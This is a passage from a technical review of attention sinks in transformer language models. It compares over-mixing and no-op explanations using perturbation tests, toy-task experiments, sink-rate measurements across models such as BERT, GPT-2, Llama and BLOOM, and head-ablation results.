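Each a is the attention weight for one step of the route, summed over all heads, plus a small term for the residual connection if the route stays at the same token. C is the most that any layer can magnify a change. Weight on BOS reduces the factors on routes between other tokens, and a product of many such factors shrinks quickly.

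More layers and more heads raise this limit. Longer texts add to the problem in a different way, because softmax attention can't stay sharply focused as the number of tokens grows. Barbero and colleagues therefore predict stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. The formula does not strictly imply this, because it gives only an upper limit on the effect and does not show that the effect becomes large without a sink. It also ignores how changing a token alters the attention weights.

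Súkeník and colleagues examined whether real transformers need this protection. In principle they might not, because for a given set of token vectors, a suitable OV circuit can keep the tokens distinct even if attention is perfectly even. But when the researchers replaced the attention of individual heads with an even average in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B, the tokens became considerably more alike. About half the heads met a mathematical condition under which more even attention must raise similarity, and few met the condition for the opposite. This supports the central assumption of the over-mixing theory, although the study measured single attention steps rather than the accumulated effect of a whole network.

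*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) is also consistent with this explanation. It reports that mixing drops abruptly after the first few layers, while attention to BOS rises.

### Perturbation tests on Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare, then changed "the greatest writer" to "the best writer". The number of tokens stayed the same, so they could compare the two versions position by position in every layer. The changed word affected the other tokens' vectors much more when BOS was missing from the start. Attention maps from four heads were also smoother without BOS, as the theory predicts.

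In another test, they asked the model to add up lists of numbers, with up to about 1,000 terms. They measured how far the final token vectors lay from their average. The vectors were more spread out with BOS, and the gap grew as the lists got longer. But this measure increases when the vectors are longer as well as when their directions differ more, so a larger spread need not mean that the tokens are easier to tell apart.

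Both tests share a weakness. Gemma is meant to receive BOS at the start of every input, and small models trained with BOS always in first place predict text far worse without it. Some of the extra sensitivity may therefore come from the model malfunctioning in general. The perturbation result also comes from changing only one word in one paragraph. It would be better to train one model with sinks and another without them, then change many words in the inputs to each.

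### Model size and context length

Barbero and colleagues tested the prediction about size on the Llama 3.1 family. Using the first 64 tokens of 170 texts, they counted a head as a strong sink if its average attention weight on BOS exceeded 0.8.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
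| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The figure of roughly 80 percent for the largest model is the share of heads that gave BOS more than 0.8 of their attention. The more precise share is 78 percent, which means at least 62 percent of all attention went to BOS.

The increase with size is consistent with the over-mixing theory, but Ran-Milo's account can explain it too. A model with 16 times as many heads can have more specialised ones, and a specialised head's function applies at fewer positions. The three models also differ in depth, width and number of heads, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

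The evidence on context length is better controlled. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on contexts of 128 to 2,048 tokens, using 5 billion training tokens for each model. This time they counted heads with an average weight above 0.3 on the first token. Such heads were almost absent in the model trained on 128-token contexts and much more common in those trained on longer ones, although all the models reached similar losses. A simple no-op account doesn't predict this, because even a 128-token text has many positions where a head has no match.

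In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) agree that the context lengths used in training matter, but argue that sinks bias some heads towards nearby tokens. They say the other main cause of sinks is the number of dimensions in each head. Head dimension can't explain the trend in Llama 3.1, because all three models have 128 dimensions per head. Sun and colleagues also report that a different model design can suppress sinks without harming language modelling. If so, sinks are one way to control mixing, and a model can learn to do without them.

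### Telling the two accounts apart

Both theories treat the sink as useful and predict that removing BOS will harm a model that relies on it. They also predict that sinks will fade if every head has a gate, because a closed gate stops the head from both mixing tokens and writing output. But Ran-Milo argues that an idle head must avoid writing any output, while Barbero and colleagues argue that it must avoid passing information between tokens.

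Ran-Milo's one-layer experiment shows that sinks can form without over-mixing, since a single layer can't average repeatedly. But the sinks in a model with 126 layers may have a different cause.

Heads in which tokens attend to themselves distinguish between the theories more clearly. Such a head moves no information between tokens, so it prevents over-mixing, but it still adds a processed copy of each token to the residual stream. Súkeník and colleagues found that at least 40 percent of the attention went from tokens to themselves in 6 percent of the heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5 percent in Gemma 7B.

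Súkeník and colleagues show that sinks can be easier to learn than self-attention, in which each token attends to itself. A sink needs only one direction that all queries share, while self-attention needs each token's query to match its own key. Training usually penalises large weights, and in their simplest case the penalty grows with the square root of the number of positions for a sink and with the number itself for self-attention. At 1,024 positions, the penalty is 32 units for a sink and 1,024 for self-attention. Sinks could therefore be more common even if their only purpose were to prevent over-mixing, so their greater frequency does not by itself show that heads need to write nothing.

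The value of the sink token provides another test. A large value that is the same for all recipients adds one shared vector to every token, which preserves the differences between tokens but is not a zero output. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found both sinks with small values and sinks that write a shared vector in DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta. Setting the sink's value to zero barely changed the final vectors for the first kind but changed them substantially for the second. For the second kind, a sink value taken from another image worked nearly as well as the original, so most of the shared vector was constant across images. This is evidence against only a strict version of the no-op account, because a constant output is nearly as harmless as zero. The result also comes from image models, in which every position can attend to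 every other.

A more decisive experiment would give each head an easy way to attend only to its own position, without letting it set its output to zero. If over-mixing is the main reason for sinks, most of them should disappear when the model trains with this option. If sinks form because heads need a way to output nothing, heads should keep attending to BOS. A reverse test would train a deep model on a task in which every head has something useful to copy at every position, so that any sinks that formed could not be no-ops. Neither Ran-Milo nor Barbero and colleagues ran either experiment.

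## Small models trained on tasks with a known solution

A researcher can train two copies of a small transformer on an artificial task, identical except that one has no BOS token. If the researcher also knows a correct algorithm for the task, they can check whether the model learned it or found a shortcut that happens to fit the training data. Ran-Milo ran this type of experiment, but changed the softmax and kept the token.

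### A head with work at only a few positions

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, designed a task called bigram-backcopy. Each text starts with BOS, followed by characters from a set of 64. After most characters, the next one depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. The exceptions are the triggers "t", "e" and the space. After a trigger, the model must repeat the character before it, so "ot" continues with "o". An attention head is therefore useful only at triggers.

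A model with one layer and one head learned the task almost perfectly. The head attended to the preceding character at triggers and elsewhere mainly to BOS, which had the shortest value vector in the text. When Guo and colleagues set the head's output to zero, copying became worse than chance, but predictions after ordinary characters were as good as before. This is better evidence of a no-op after ordinary characters than an attention map, because it directly tests whether the head's output affects the predictions.

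The model had nearly learned both parts of the task by step 1,000, but the BOS score kept rising until about step 100,000, and the BOS value vector kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this as mutual reinforcement. As long as ordinary characters keep a little weight, their values add noise to a prediction that was already right, so training raises the BOS score. As BOS gains weight, any content in its value vector disturbs the prediction more, so training shrinks that vector too. In a simplified model, they prove that the BOS score grows like half the logarithm of training time. The weight left on ordinary characters therefore falls as the inverse square root of training time, so making that weight ten times smaller takes 100 times as much training.

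The same analysis has solutions without a strong sink, in which the BOS value vector cancels whatever the head picks up from other characters. These solutions depend on the simplifying assumption that the mix of characters never changes, because a fixed vector can't cancel a mix that varies from text to text.

When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU attention, the model reached the best possible error on both parts within 200 steps. The BOS score did not rise and the value vector did not shrink. Ran-Milo later got the same result on a different task.

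If there is no BOS, an ordinary token can become the default. Liu, in *Sparse attention 5* (2026), trained a one-layer model on independently drawn random tokens, so attention could never help. BOS absorbed much of the attention when it was present, and the most frequent tokens did so when it was absent. Liu shows only a few example texts, but the result suggests that frequency alone can make a token a default, which would fit the role of full stops and commas in real text.

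### Brackets and the empty stack

Nested brackets naturally include cases with no match. In "([])", the "(" is still open after the "]", but nothing is open after the final ")", so there is no bracket to attend to. A conventional program would keep a stack, a list to which it adds each opening bracket and from which it removes the latest one when a closing bracket arrives. The strings in which all brackets pair up correctly form a Dyck language, and Dyck-2 is the version with two bracket types.

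Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on longer ones. At every position, the model had to predict all the brackets that could legally come next, and one mistake made the whole string count as wrong. Some models received an extra starting symbol, T. The table gives the percentage of strings each model got right.

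| Language | 76–100 symbols, without T | 76–100 symbols, with T | 102–126 symbols, without T | 102–126 symbols, with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100 | 100 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Dyck-2 | 14.5 | 93.3 | 0.006 | 58.8 |
| Dyck-3 | 32.6 | 93.2 | 5.5 | 66.9 |
| Dyck-4 | 42.9 | 93.8 | 9.1 | 72.4 |

On the longest Dyck-2 strings, accuracy was 58.82 percent with the symbol and a reported 0.006 percent without it. The second figure is odd, since one correct string out of 5,000 would already be 0.02 percent. It may be an average over several runs or a fraction that should read 0.6 percent. The symbol hardly mattered for Dyck-1, which needs only a running count of open brackets.

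Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the same comparison on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time. The LSTMs in this study had no attention. The starting symbol, T, made them slightly worse, lowering their score on the longest Dyck-2 strings from 73.2 to 70.9 percent. So T carries no useful information of its own, and the benefit must come from how attention uses it.

In the second layer's attention maps, each symbol attended almost entirely to one earlier symbol or to itself. One head behaved like a stack. In that head, a closing bracket attended to the last bracket that was still open, or to T if there was none. Ebrahimi and colleagues interpreted T as marking an empty stack.

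They also measured how often the maps agreed with a real stack. Agreement was perfect with T at the lengths used in training, but close to zero on Dyck-2 without it, even for strings of 40 to 50 symbols, which the model without T got almost entirely right. That model had evidently learned another method, which failed on longer strings. The measure skipped closing brackets that left nothing open, so the model without T was not penalized for lacking a default. The starting symbol therefore changed how the model handled brackets that did have a proper target. The maps are only suggestive, though, because nobody disabled the stack-like head to see whether accuracy would fall.

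In a later study, *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, Hayakawa and Sato (2024) trained models on Dyck-8 with and without BOS and saw no noticeable difference. They also proved that a transformer can make its own start signal if each position attends only to earlier ones and the first two tokens differ.

Several differences could explain the conflict. Hayakawa and Sato tested strings at most 1.2 times as long as those in training, while Ebrahimi and colleagues went up to 2.5 times. The first two tokens are also more likely to differ with eight types of bracket than with two. Hayakawa and Sato measured the average probability of the correct closing bracket, which is a much easier standard than getting whole strings right. A model that is right 99 percent of the time at each position would get about 30 percent of 120-symbol strings entirely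 right. Dyck languages don't require BOS, though it may make a stack-like solution easier to find or more robust.

### Counting against a reference token

Softmax attention averages over tokens, so it loses their counts unless the head has a fixed reference, such as BOS in the hand-built counters. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives the example of "10" and "1100". A transformer that has no positional encodings, and in which every position attends to the whole input, cannot distinguish the two strings because half the digits in each are ones.

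Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, measured how much BOS helps. Their one-layer models read ten tokens from an alphabet of 32 and had to output how often each token occurred. With BOS, a model with only two hidden neurons in its feed-forward layer reached 99.9 percent accuracy. Without BOS, softmax models came close to 100 percent only with at least 32 hidden neurons, because they have to keep a separate tally for each token in the alphabet. When the researchers removed the softmax, a single hidden neuron was enough even without BOS, which confirms that the normalisation causes the problem.

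The trained model used BOS differently from the hand-built one. It gave low weights to copies of the current token and high weights to different tokens. Since the input always has ten tokens, more copies leave fewer different tokens to compete with BOS for attention, so the weight on BOS rises with the count. A later layer can decode the count whether the weight rises or falls, but someone looking for the hand-built solution would expect it to fall.

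Whether a model needs BOS also depends on its positional encodings. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, gave transformers a row of identical letters and asked for the running count modulo 10, which starts again from 0 after every 9. Without BOS, models with no positional encodings and models with rotary position embedding (RoPE), the method used in Llama, both scored about 12 percent on strings of the training length, which is close to chance. Adding BOS raised both to 100 percent. Models that add a fixed or learned position vector to each token's vector scored 100 percent without BOS.

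If all tokens are identical, their value vectors are too, so every weighted average of them is the same. RoPE changes the queries and keys but not the values, so it can shift attention among these tokens without affecting the output. BOS has a different value vector, and its share of the average changes with each added letter. The models with BOS still didn't learn to count in general. On strings of 51 to 100 letters, they scored about 10 percent without positional encodings and at most 42 percent with RoPE.

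BOS did help with longer strings in another of Chang and Bisk's tasks, which required a separate running count for each of ten tokens. The table shows the accuracy of one-layer models on strings longer than those in training, using the best of five runs.

| Positional encoding | Without BOS | With BOS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 99.5% |
| Fixed wave pattern | 68.8% | 98.3% |
| Learned vector for each position | 10.6% | 99.4% |
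| Single number for each position | 61.3% | 98.3% |
| RoPE | 29.9% | 68.2% |

Chang and Bisk argue that a model without BOS must identify the first token before using it as a reference. With BOS, the model can skip this step and needs one fewer layer. RoPE remains worse because it makes attention depend on distance, which the head must ignore in this task. With two layers, BOS lowered the RoPE model's score from 49.1 to 40.9 percent.

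### BOS as a bias term, and its substitutes

Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Counting*, examined what a model uses as its reference when BOS is missing. Their inputs were strings of 512 zeros, ones and square brackets. The model had to count the ones in each of four regions marked off by the brackets. The model had one layer to read the string and one to answer, each with a single head.

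In the first layer of the best model, each 1 attended to the brackets before it and so recorded which region it was in. In the second layer, the query for a region attended only to the 1s in that region and to BOS. BOS added a fixed contribution that later steps could compare with that of the 1s. Golkar and colleagues call this a bias term, the usual name for a constant that a network adds regardless of its input. The model was nearly perfect and also handled shorter strings and strings with only three regions.

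One of the models trained without BOS relied on a different constant, the four closing brackets in every training string, one for each region. Its head attended to these brackets, whose value vectors had almost the same effect on the output as those of BOS in the other model. The model did well on shorter strings but failed on strings with three regions. Another solution used the zeros, which make up about half of a string of random digits. It worked on strings with three regions but failed on shorter strings.

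A simplified version of the bracket solution shows how the error arises. Suppose the head gives equal weight to every closing bracket and every 1 in the region. With four brackets, as in training, and 12 ones, the brackets receive 4/16, or 0.25, of the weight, and the model learns to output 12 for that share. With three brackets and the same 12 ones, the brackets receive 3/15, or 0.20. In training, a share of 0.20 corresponded to 16 ones (4/20), so the model outputs 16.

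All of these solutions were accurate on data like the training data. The bracket is an ordinary part of the input and marks the regions in the first layer. In the second layer, it serves as a constant because it always occurs four times.

### Pseudo-counts in induction heads

BOS can also represent the prediction a model should make before it has seen much evidence. An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed the last few tokens when they appeared earlier in the text. Pure counting gives zero probability to any continuation that hasn't occurred yet, which is too extreme after only two or three observations. Additive smoothing, the classical fix, adds a small number called a pseudo-count to the count of every possible continuation.

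D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, prove that a two-layer transformer with an induction head can do this with BOS. The head attends to each token that followed an earlier copy of the current context, and also to BOS, whose value vector spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary. If the head ignores partial matches, its prediction for token m is:

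```
probability(m) = (N(m) + α) / (N + α × V)
```

N is the number of times the context has occurred, N(m) is the number of times m followed it, V is the size of the vocabulary and α is the pseudo-count for each token.

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B, C, D and E, the context is "AB", and α is 1. BOS must count as much as five matches, so its score must be ln 5, or about 1.61, higher than a match's score. If "AB" has occurred three times, followed by C twice and by D once, BOS receives 5/8 of the weight and each match receives 1/8. C gets 2/8 from its two matches and 1/8 from BOS, which adds up to 0.375.

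| Earlier occurrences of "AB" | Weight on BOS | C | D | A, B and E, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 (C twice, D once) | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 30 (C 20 times, D 10 times) | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The same fixed BOS score works for all three rows, and the prediction moves smoothly from a pure guess to nearly pure counting. BOS scores higher than a match here, unlike in Tracr, so one match changes the prediction only slightly. The BOS value vector also contributes to the prediction, so attending to BOS is not a no-op. If that vector were zero, the model would give A, B and E no probability.

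D'Angelo and colleagues trained models on sequences in which each token depended on the previous two, with a vocabulary of five and a new random set of probabilities for every sequence. When the probabilities for different contexts were unrelated, additive smoothing was optimal. Trained models with BOS came close to it, and they attended to exact matches and BOS, as the theory predicts. But the researchers had fixed BOS's input vector to the neutral one from their proof, so the models learned how much weight to give BOS without having to discover a suitable token.

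Models without BOS also did well. They smoothed their estimates by giving some weight to partial matches, which are contexts that shared only one of the two tokens with the current context. When the data gave similar contexts similar probabilities, even models with BOS used partial matches. BOS is therefore one of several ways a model can avoid overconfident estimates, and which one it uses depends on what works best on the training data.

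### When several tokens match

There is much less evidence that special tokens help break ties between several matches than that they act as default targets when nothing matches. No experiment here shows a trained head using BOS to choose between two equally good tokens.

Often the head splits its attention among tied tokens. The induction heads in D'Angelo and colleagues' models gave all exact matches the same weight, which is correct when the goal is to estimate a probability. Liu found similar behavior in a task where the next token depended only on the current one. The ideal head would attend to its own position, but the trained head divided its attention among all earlier copies of the same token. This didn't change the head's output, because the model had no positional encodings and the copies therefore had identical values.

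Sorting is a harder test, because duplicates must appear in the output the right number of times. In 2023, Qi and Zhong trained models with one layer and one head to sort lists of up to ten digits. The head in their most successful model gave almost equal attention to all digits from 0 to 8, for most output positions. The weight on BOS, relative to these digits, rose in a nearly straight line from the first output position to the last. To fill position k, counting from 0, the model picks the x with the highest value of:

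```
Σ min(0, aᵢ − x) + (k + 0.5) × x
```

The sum runs over the digits aᵢ in the list and penalises x for exceeding them. The second term, which comes from BOS, rewards larger x. For the list 5, 2, 5, the penalty is zero up to x = 2, then grows by 1 per step up to 5 and by 3 per step beyond that. At position 0 the reward is 0.5 per step, so the total peaks at 2. At positions 1 and 2 the rewards are 1.5 and 2.5 per step, which outweigh a penalty of 1 but not one of 3, so both totals peak at 5 and the output is 2, 5, 5. BOS is essential to this method because it sets the rank of the digit to output, but the tie between the two 5s never has to be broken.

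A model that had access to the numbers it had already output did worse, sorting 98.6 percent of random lists correctly. It relied partly on finding the next larger number, a content-based rule that fails when the next number is a duplicate. Accuracy rose to 100 percent when Qi and Zhong prevented the model's queries from depending on the previous number.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, used a name-repetition task in which the model must choose between two names. After a sequence such as BOS, John, Mary, Mary and a marker, the model must output John, the name that occurs only once. A model with one layer and one head divided its attention about equally between the two names and gave each a probability of about 50 percent.

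With a second head, the model solved the task perfectly. The first head still added both names to the output. The second attended to the repeated name and to the other name in the opening pair, and its output mostly raised the correct name's score and lowered the wrong one's. Without positional encodings, accuracy was only about 70 percent. So the tie-breaker was a combination of position and repetition, not BOS. BOS may still have contributed indirectly, because every sequence contained it and Adhikari never removed it. All 60 possible sequences were in the training data, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the model would work on new names.

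Ebrahimi and colleagues' bracket models offer the best hint of such an indirect role. These models often have to match a closing bracket to the last of several open brackets, and the model with T did this far more reliably. Hayakawa and Sato's proofs include a possible mechanism in which early layers use BOS to compute positions and nesting depth, and a later head uses both to find the nearest bracket at the right depth. BOS would then supply the information needed to break the tie without receiving any attention from that later head. Nobody has checked whether the bracket models work this way.

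### From toy tasks to language models

The design of these tasks determines how often a head has nothing to do or needs a constant, so we can't use Bigram-backcopy to estimate how often heads in a language model are idle. Most of the models also have only one or two heads, so without BOS they have few other ways to mark the first position or produce a constant, while a language model with a thousand heads has many.

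A language model may not learn the neat solution even if it could represent it. Golkar and colleagues gave their counting task to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024. Without writing out intermediate steps, it got about 2 percent of the counts right at 512 symbols, while their best two-layer model was almost perfect. Training on one task for thousands of steps favours a dedicated counter, but training on general text may not.

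Shortcuts are also much harder to identify in language models. Golkar and colleagues exposed the bracket solution by changing only the number of regions, which they could do because they knew which quantities had stayed constant in training. Ordinary text has countless regularities of this kind, and there is no known correct algorithm for predicting the next word to compare a head's behaviour with.

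Some predictions from toy tasks can be tested on larger models. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but attends mostly to the first token in Wikipedia text, much like the head in their small model. They also followed the training of OLMo 7B, an open language model. As in the bigram-backcopy task, the first token's value vectors shrank during training, and by the end nearly all queries gave that token about the same score. They could not determine whether the score had grown logarithmically, as their theorem predicts.

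## How much attention trained models give to uninformative tokens

Researchers estimate how often heads in language models are idle by recording every head's attention weights on ordinary text and adding up the share that goes to tokens such as [SEP] or the first token. This share is often more than half of all attention, but it overstates how many heads are idle. Researchers can switch off only a far smaller share of heads before the model performs worse.

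### Attention to [SEP] in BERT

Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through BERT. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. Most passages contained two [SEP] tokens, so attention spread evenly across tokens would have given them about 1.6 percent. Heads in the early layers attended more to [CLS], and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas. All of these tokens are reliably available, because BERT's training on predicting hidden words never hides [CLS] or [SEP], and full stops and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the".

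Heads directed more than 90 percent of their attention from [SEP] to [SEP] tokens. This is evidence against the explanation that [SEP] collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read, since heads would then have to attend broadly over the passage from [SEP]. The behavior of the head for direct objects, which attends to [SEP] by default, fits the no-op explanation better. From a direct object, this head picks the right verb 86.8 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for always choosing the word two places back. The score ignores attention to [SEP] and [CLS], so it shows which of the remaining words gets the most attention but not how much it gets.

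Clark and colleagues also calculated how much BERT's prediction error would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, this gradient was very small for [SEP], so giving [SEP] slightly more or less attention barely affects the predictions. The test covers only small changes, so it can't show what would happen if all of that attention went to other tokens.

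### The first token in GPT-2

GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2019, has no BOS token at the start of its input, so its first token is usually an ordinary word. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) noted that many of GPT-2's heads still put all their attention on that first token. The paper called this a null pattern, which seemed to occur when the text lacked the property the head responds to, and suggested giving models a dedicated null position.

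Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured attention to the first token on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. On average, 57 percent of attention went to that token, and some heads gave it more than 97 percent. Heads in the first layers gave it little. In a 28-token sentence, about the average length in their data, spreading attention evenly would give the first token an average of 14 percent, because early positions have few tokens to attend to.

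They removed this "null attention" before studying what else the heads attend to. One head in layer 9, for example, gives 43 percent of its remaining attention to nouns. If it gave the first token the average 57 percent, nouns would receive only about 18 percent of its total attention.

The choice of measure also affects the result. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in GPT-2 Medium received 52 percent of all attention, and that it received more attention than any other token in 76 percent of head-query pairs. The second figure is higher because a token can rank first with a small share, such as 10 percent when no other token gets more than 5. In Llama models, the first token received the most attention in up to 98 percent of pairs, though its share of all attention could be smaller.

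### The sink rate

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced a measure that counts heads instead of adding up attention:

```
a(head)   = average of weight(i, 1) over positions i = 1 to T
sink rate = share of heads with a(head) > 0.3
```

They set T, the text length in tokens, to 64. If a head spread its attention evenly, the first token would receive about 0.07 on average, so a head must give it about four times that much to count toward the sink rate. The table shows the sink rate for three kinds of input.

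| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Attention sinks still form when the input is random tokens, so they don't depend on meaningful text. In Mistral and Llama, they disappear when the input is one token repeated. These models use RoPE, so every copy has the same vector as the first token, and the attention spreads over all of them. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token, so its first token remains distinct.

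Training a model for chat changed the sink rate little in Llama, but lowered it from 97.5 to 88.3 percent in Mistral 7B. Gu and colleagues found sinks even in a version of Pythia with 14 million parameters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that still smaller models put an average of 31.6 percent of their attention on the first position, where uniform attention would put about 1 percent. The average covers three training runs, whose results varied widely. The paper compares it with an earlier measurement of 46.7 percent in a model with 15 billion parameters.

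The sink rate depends heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.3, almost every head in Llama 3 8B has a sink. With a cutoff of 0.8 and texts of the same length, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in only 46 percent of heads in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, so about half the heads probably have values between the two cutoffs. They also used the stricter cutoff for their figure of 78 percent in Llama 3.1 405B.

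Gu and colleagues looked only at the first token. Sun and colleagues counted a head if any position in the first half of the text received enough attention. This includes heads with sinks at an early newline or full stop, but it could also include heads that attend to a name the rest of the text keeps referring to.

### When sinks form during training

Gu and colleagues trained a model with about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps, and attention sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Sinks did not appear in similar models that they trained on too little text.

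Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu counts a head as a sink head if it gives the first token at least 30 times as much attention as a typical other position and none of five other patterns, such as attention to the preceding token, fits it better. On Xu's 256-token inputs, a head could qualify with only about 11 percent of its attention on the first token if it spread the rest evenly. At the end of training, sink heads made up 58 percent of heads in Pythia 1B, 81 percent in OLMo 1B and 76 percent in OLMoE, a related model that uses only some of its feed-forward parameters for each token.

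In OLMo 1B, the share rose from 7 percent after 117 billion training tokens to 70 percent after 264 billion. Xu describes this as a sharp phase transition, but the two saved versions of the model are 70,000 training steps apart, so the share could have risen steadily between them.

Induction heads formed much earlier, after about 23 billion tokens in OLMo 1B and 20 billion in OLMoE. Half of all heads had become sinks only after 264 billion and 419 billion tokens. Some early induction heads later became sinks, and the induction task then no longer depended on them. No sink head in the three models ever changed back. A head that is a sink in a finished model may therefore have had a useful function earlier in training.

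### Which layers and heads have sinks

None of Xu's models had a sink head in the first two layers at any stage of training, and Xu calls this a property of the architecture. This is not a general rule, because larger models can have sinks in those layers. Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 99 percent in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and the rate could not exceed 93.75 percent if the first two had no sinks. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) found that BOS received 78 percent of the attention in the second layer of an 18-layer robot-control model.

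Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, measured how much attention every head gives to the first position in four sizes of BLOOM, an open language model. Between 31 and 44 percent of the heads gave it more than half their attention. Those heads mostly had the same indices in every layer. In the models with 16 heads per layer, they were among the last seven.

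BLOOM uses ALiBi, a positional method that lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, at a rate that differs by head. The heads with sinks have the mildest penalties under the paper's own formula, although Schallon attributes the sinks to steep ones. With 16 heads, the penalty for a token 100 positions back is about 71 in the first head and only 0.4 in the last. A simpler explanation is that steep penalties prevent a head from attending to the first token from far away, so only heads with mild penalties can use it as a default.

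Schallon also reports that most heads give the first position either almost none of their attention or more than 80 percent, so the exact cutoff hardly matters. But it does matter in one column for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the paper gives shares between 17 and 67 percent for 18 heads. Four of them exceed the cutoff of 50 percent, but only one exceeds 60 percent.

### Why a large weight can add little

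All these surveys measure only the weights. But a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so a token's contribution also depends on the length of its vector:

```
contribution(i, j) = weight(i, j) × length of f(j),   where f(j) = W_O value(j)
```

Suppose a head gives BOS a weight of 0.9 and a verb a weight of 0.1, and f is (0.1, 0) for BOS and (0, 6) for the verb. The output is then (0.09, 0.6). The verb's contribution has length 0.6, nearly seven times BOS's 0.09, even though its weight is a ninth as large. An attention map would show 90% of the head's weight on BOS, while the output consists mostly of information about the verb.

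*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured these contributions in BERT, using the passages from Clark and colleagues. The weights on [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas were large, as before, but the contributions were generally small. For [SEP], the weight and the length of f had a rank correlation of −0.69, so its vector tended to be shorter when it received more attention. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and close to zero for other tokens.

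This supports the no-op explanation, but it is not fully independent of the gradient test. The gradient for an attention weight is the dot product of f with a vector that describes how the prediction error responds to the head's output, so a short f also makes the gradient small.

Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar effect for common words in general. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's frequency had almost no relation to its attention weight. BERT thus limits the influence of common words mainly by shortening their vectors rather than by attending to them less.

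Fu et al. and Gu et al. both found that first tokens in text generators also have short value vectors. In the second layer of the robot-control model in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, BOS has a value vector of length 0.73, while the typical length is 6.19 for words and 12.50 for parts of the camera image. Multiplying each length by the share of attention gives a contribution of about 0.57 for BOS, 0.69 for the words and 0.15 for the image. BOS therefore contributes slightly less than all the words together, even though it receives seven times as much attention. This comparison is rough because it combines averages over several heads and ignores the directions of the vectors.

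A general limitation of this method is that it doesn't account for the direction of vectors. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a constant vector can be harmless however long it is. A more direct test is to remove the head's output and see whether the model gets worse.

### Heads that a model can do without

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They started with six possible signs that a head is inactive.

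| What they measured | A head may be inactive if |
|---|---|
| Weight on the first token | the average is high |
| Spread of attention | attention concentrates on few tokens |
| Length of the first token's value vector | it is short |
| Length of all value vectors | the average is short |
| Length of the output at the last token | it is short |
| Length of the output at all tokens | the average is short |

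A second version of each score divides it by the average for heads in the same layer, making 12 scores in total. For every input, the researchers zeroed the outputs of the heads that a score selected while the model answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then looked for the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original.

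| Model | Selected by first-token weight | Selected by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The average of 12.2 percent is far below the sink rates, which exceed 90 percent in some Llama models. The table is slightly unfair to first-token weight, because its last column uses the best of 11 scores for each model. But one score, the average length of a head's output relative to the layer, was the best for eight of the 14 models. This score also selects heads that attend to several tokens with short value vectors, which first-token weight can miss.

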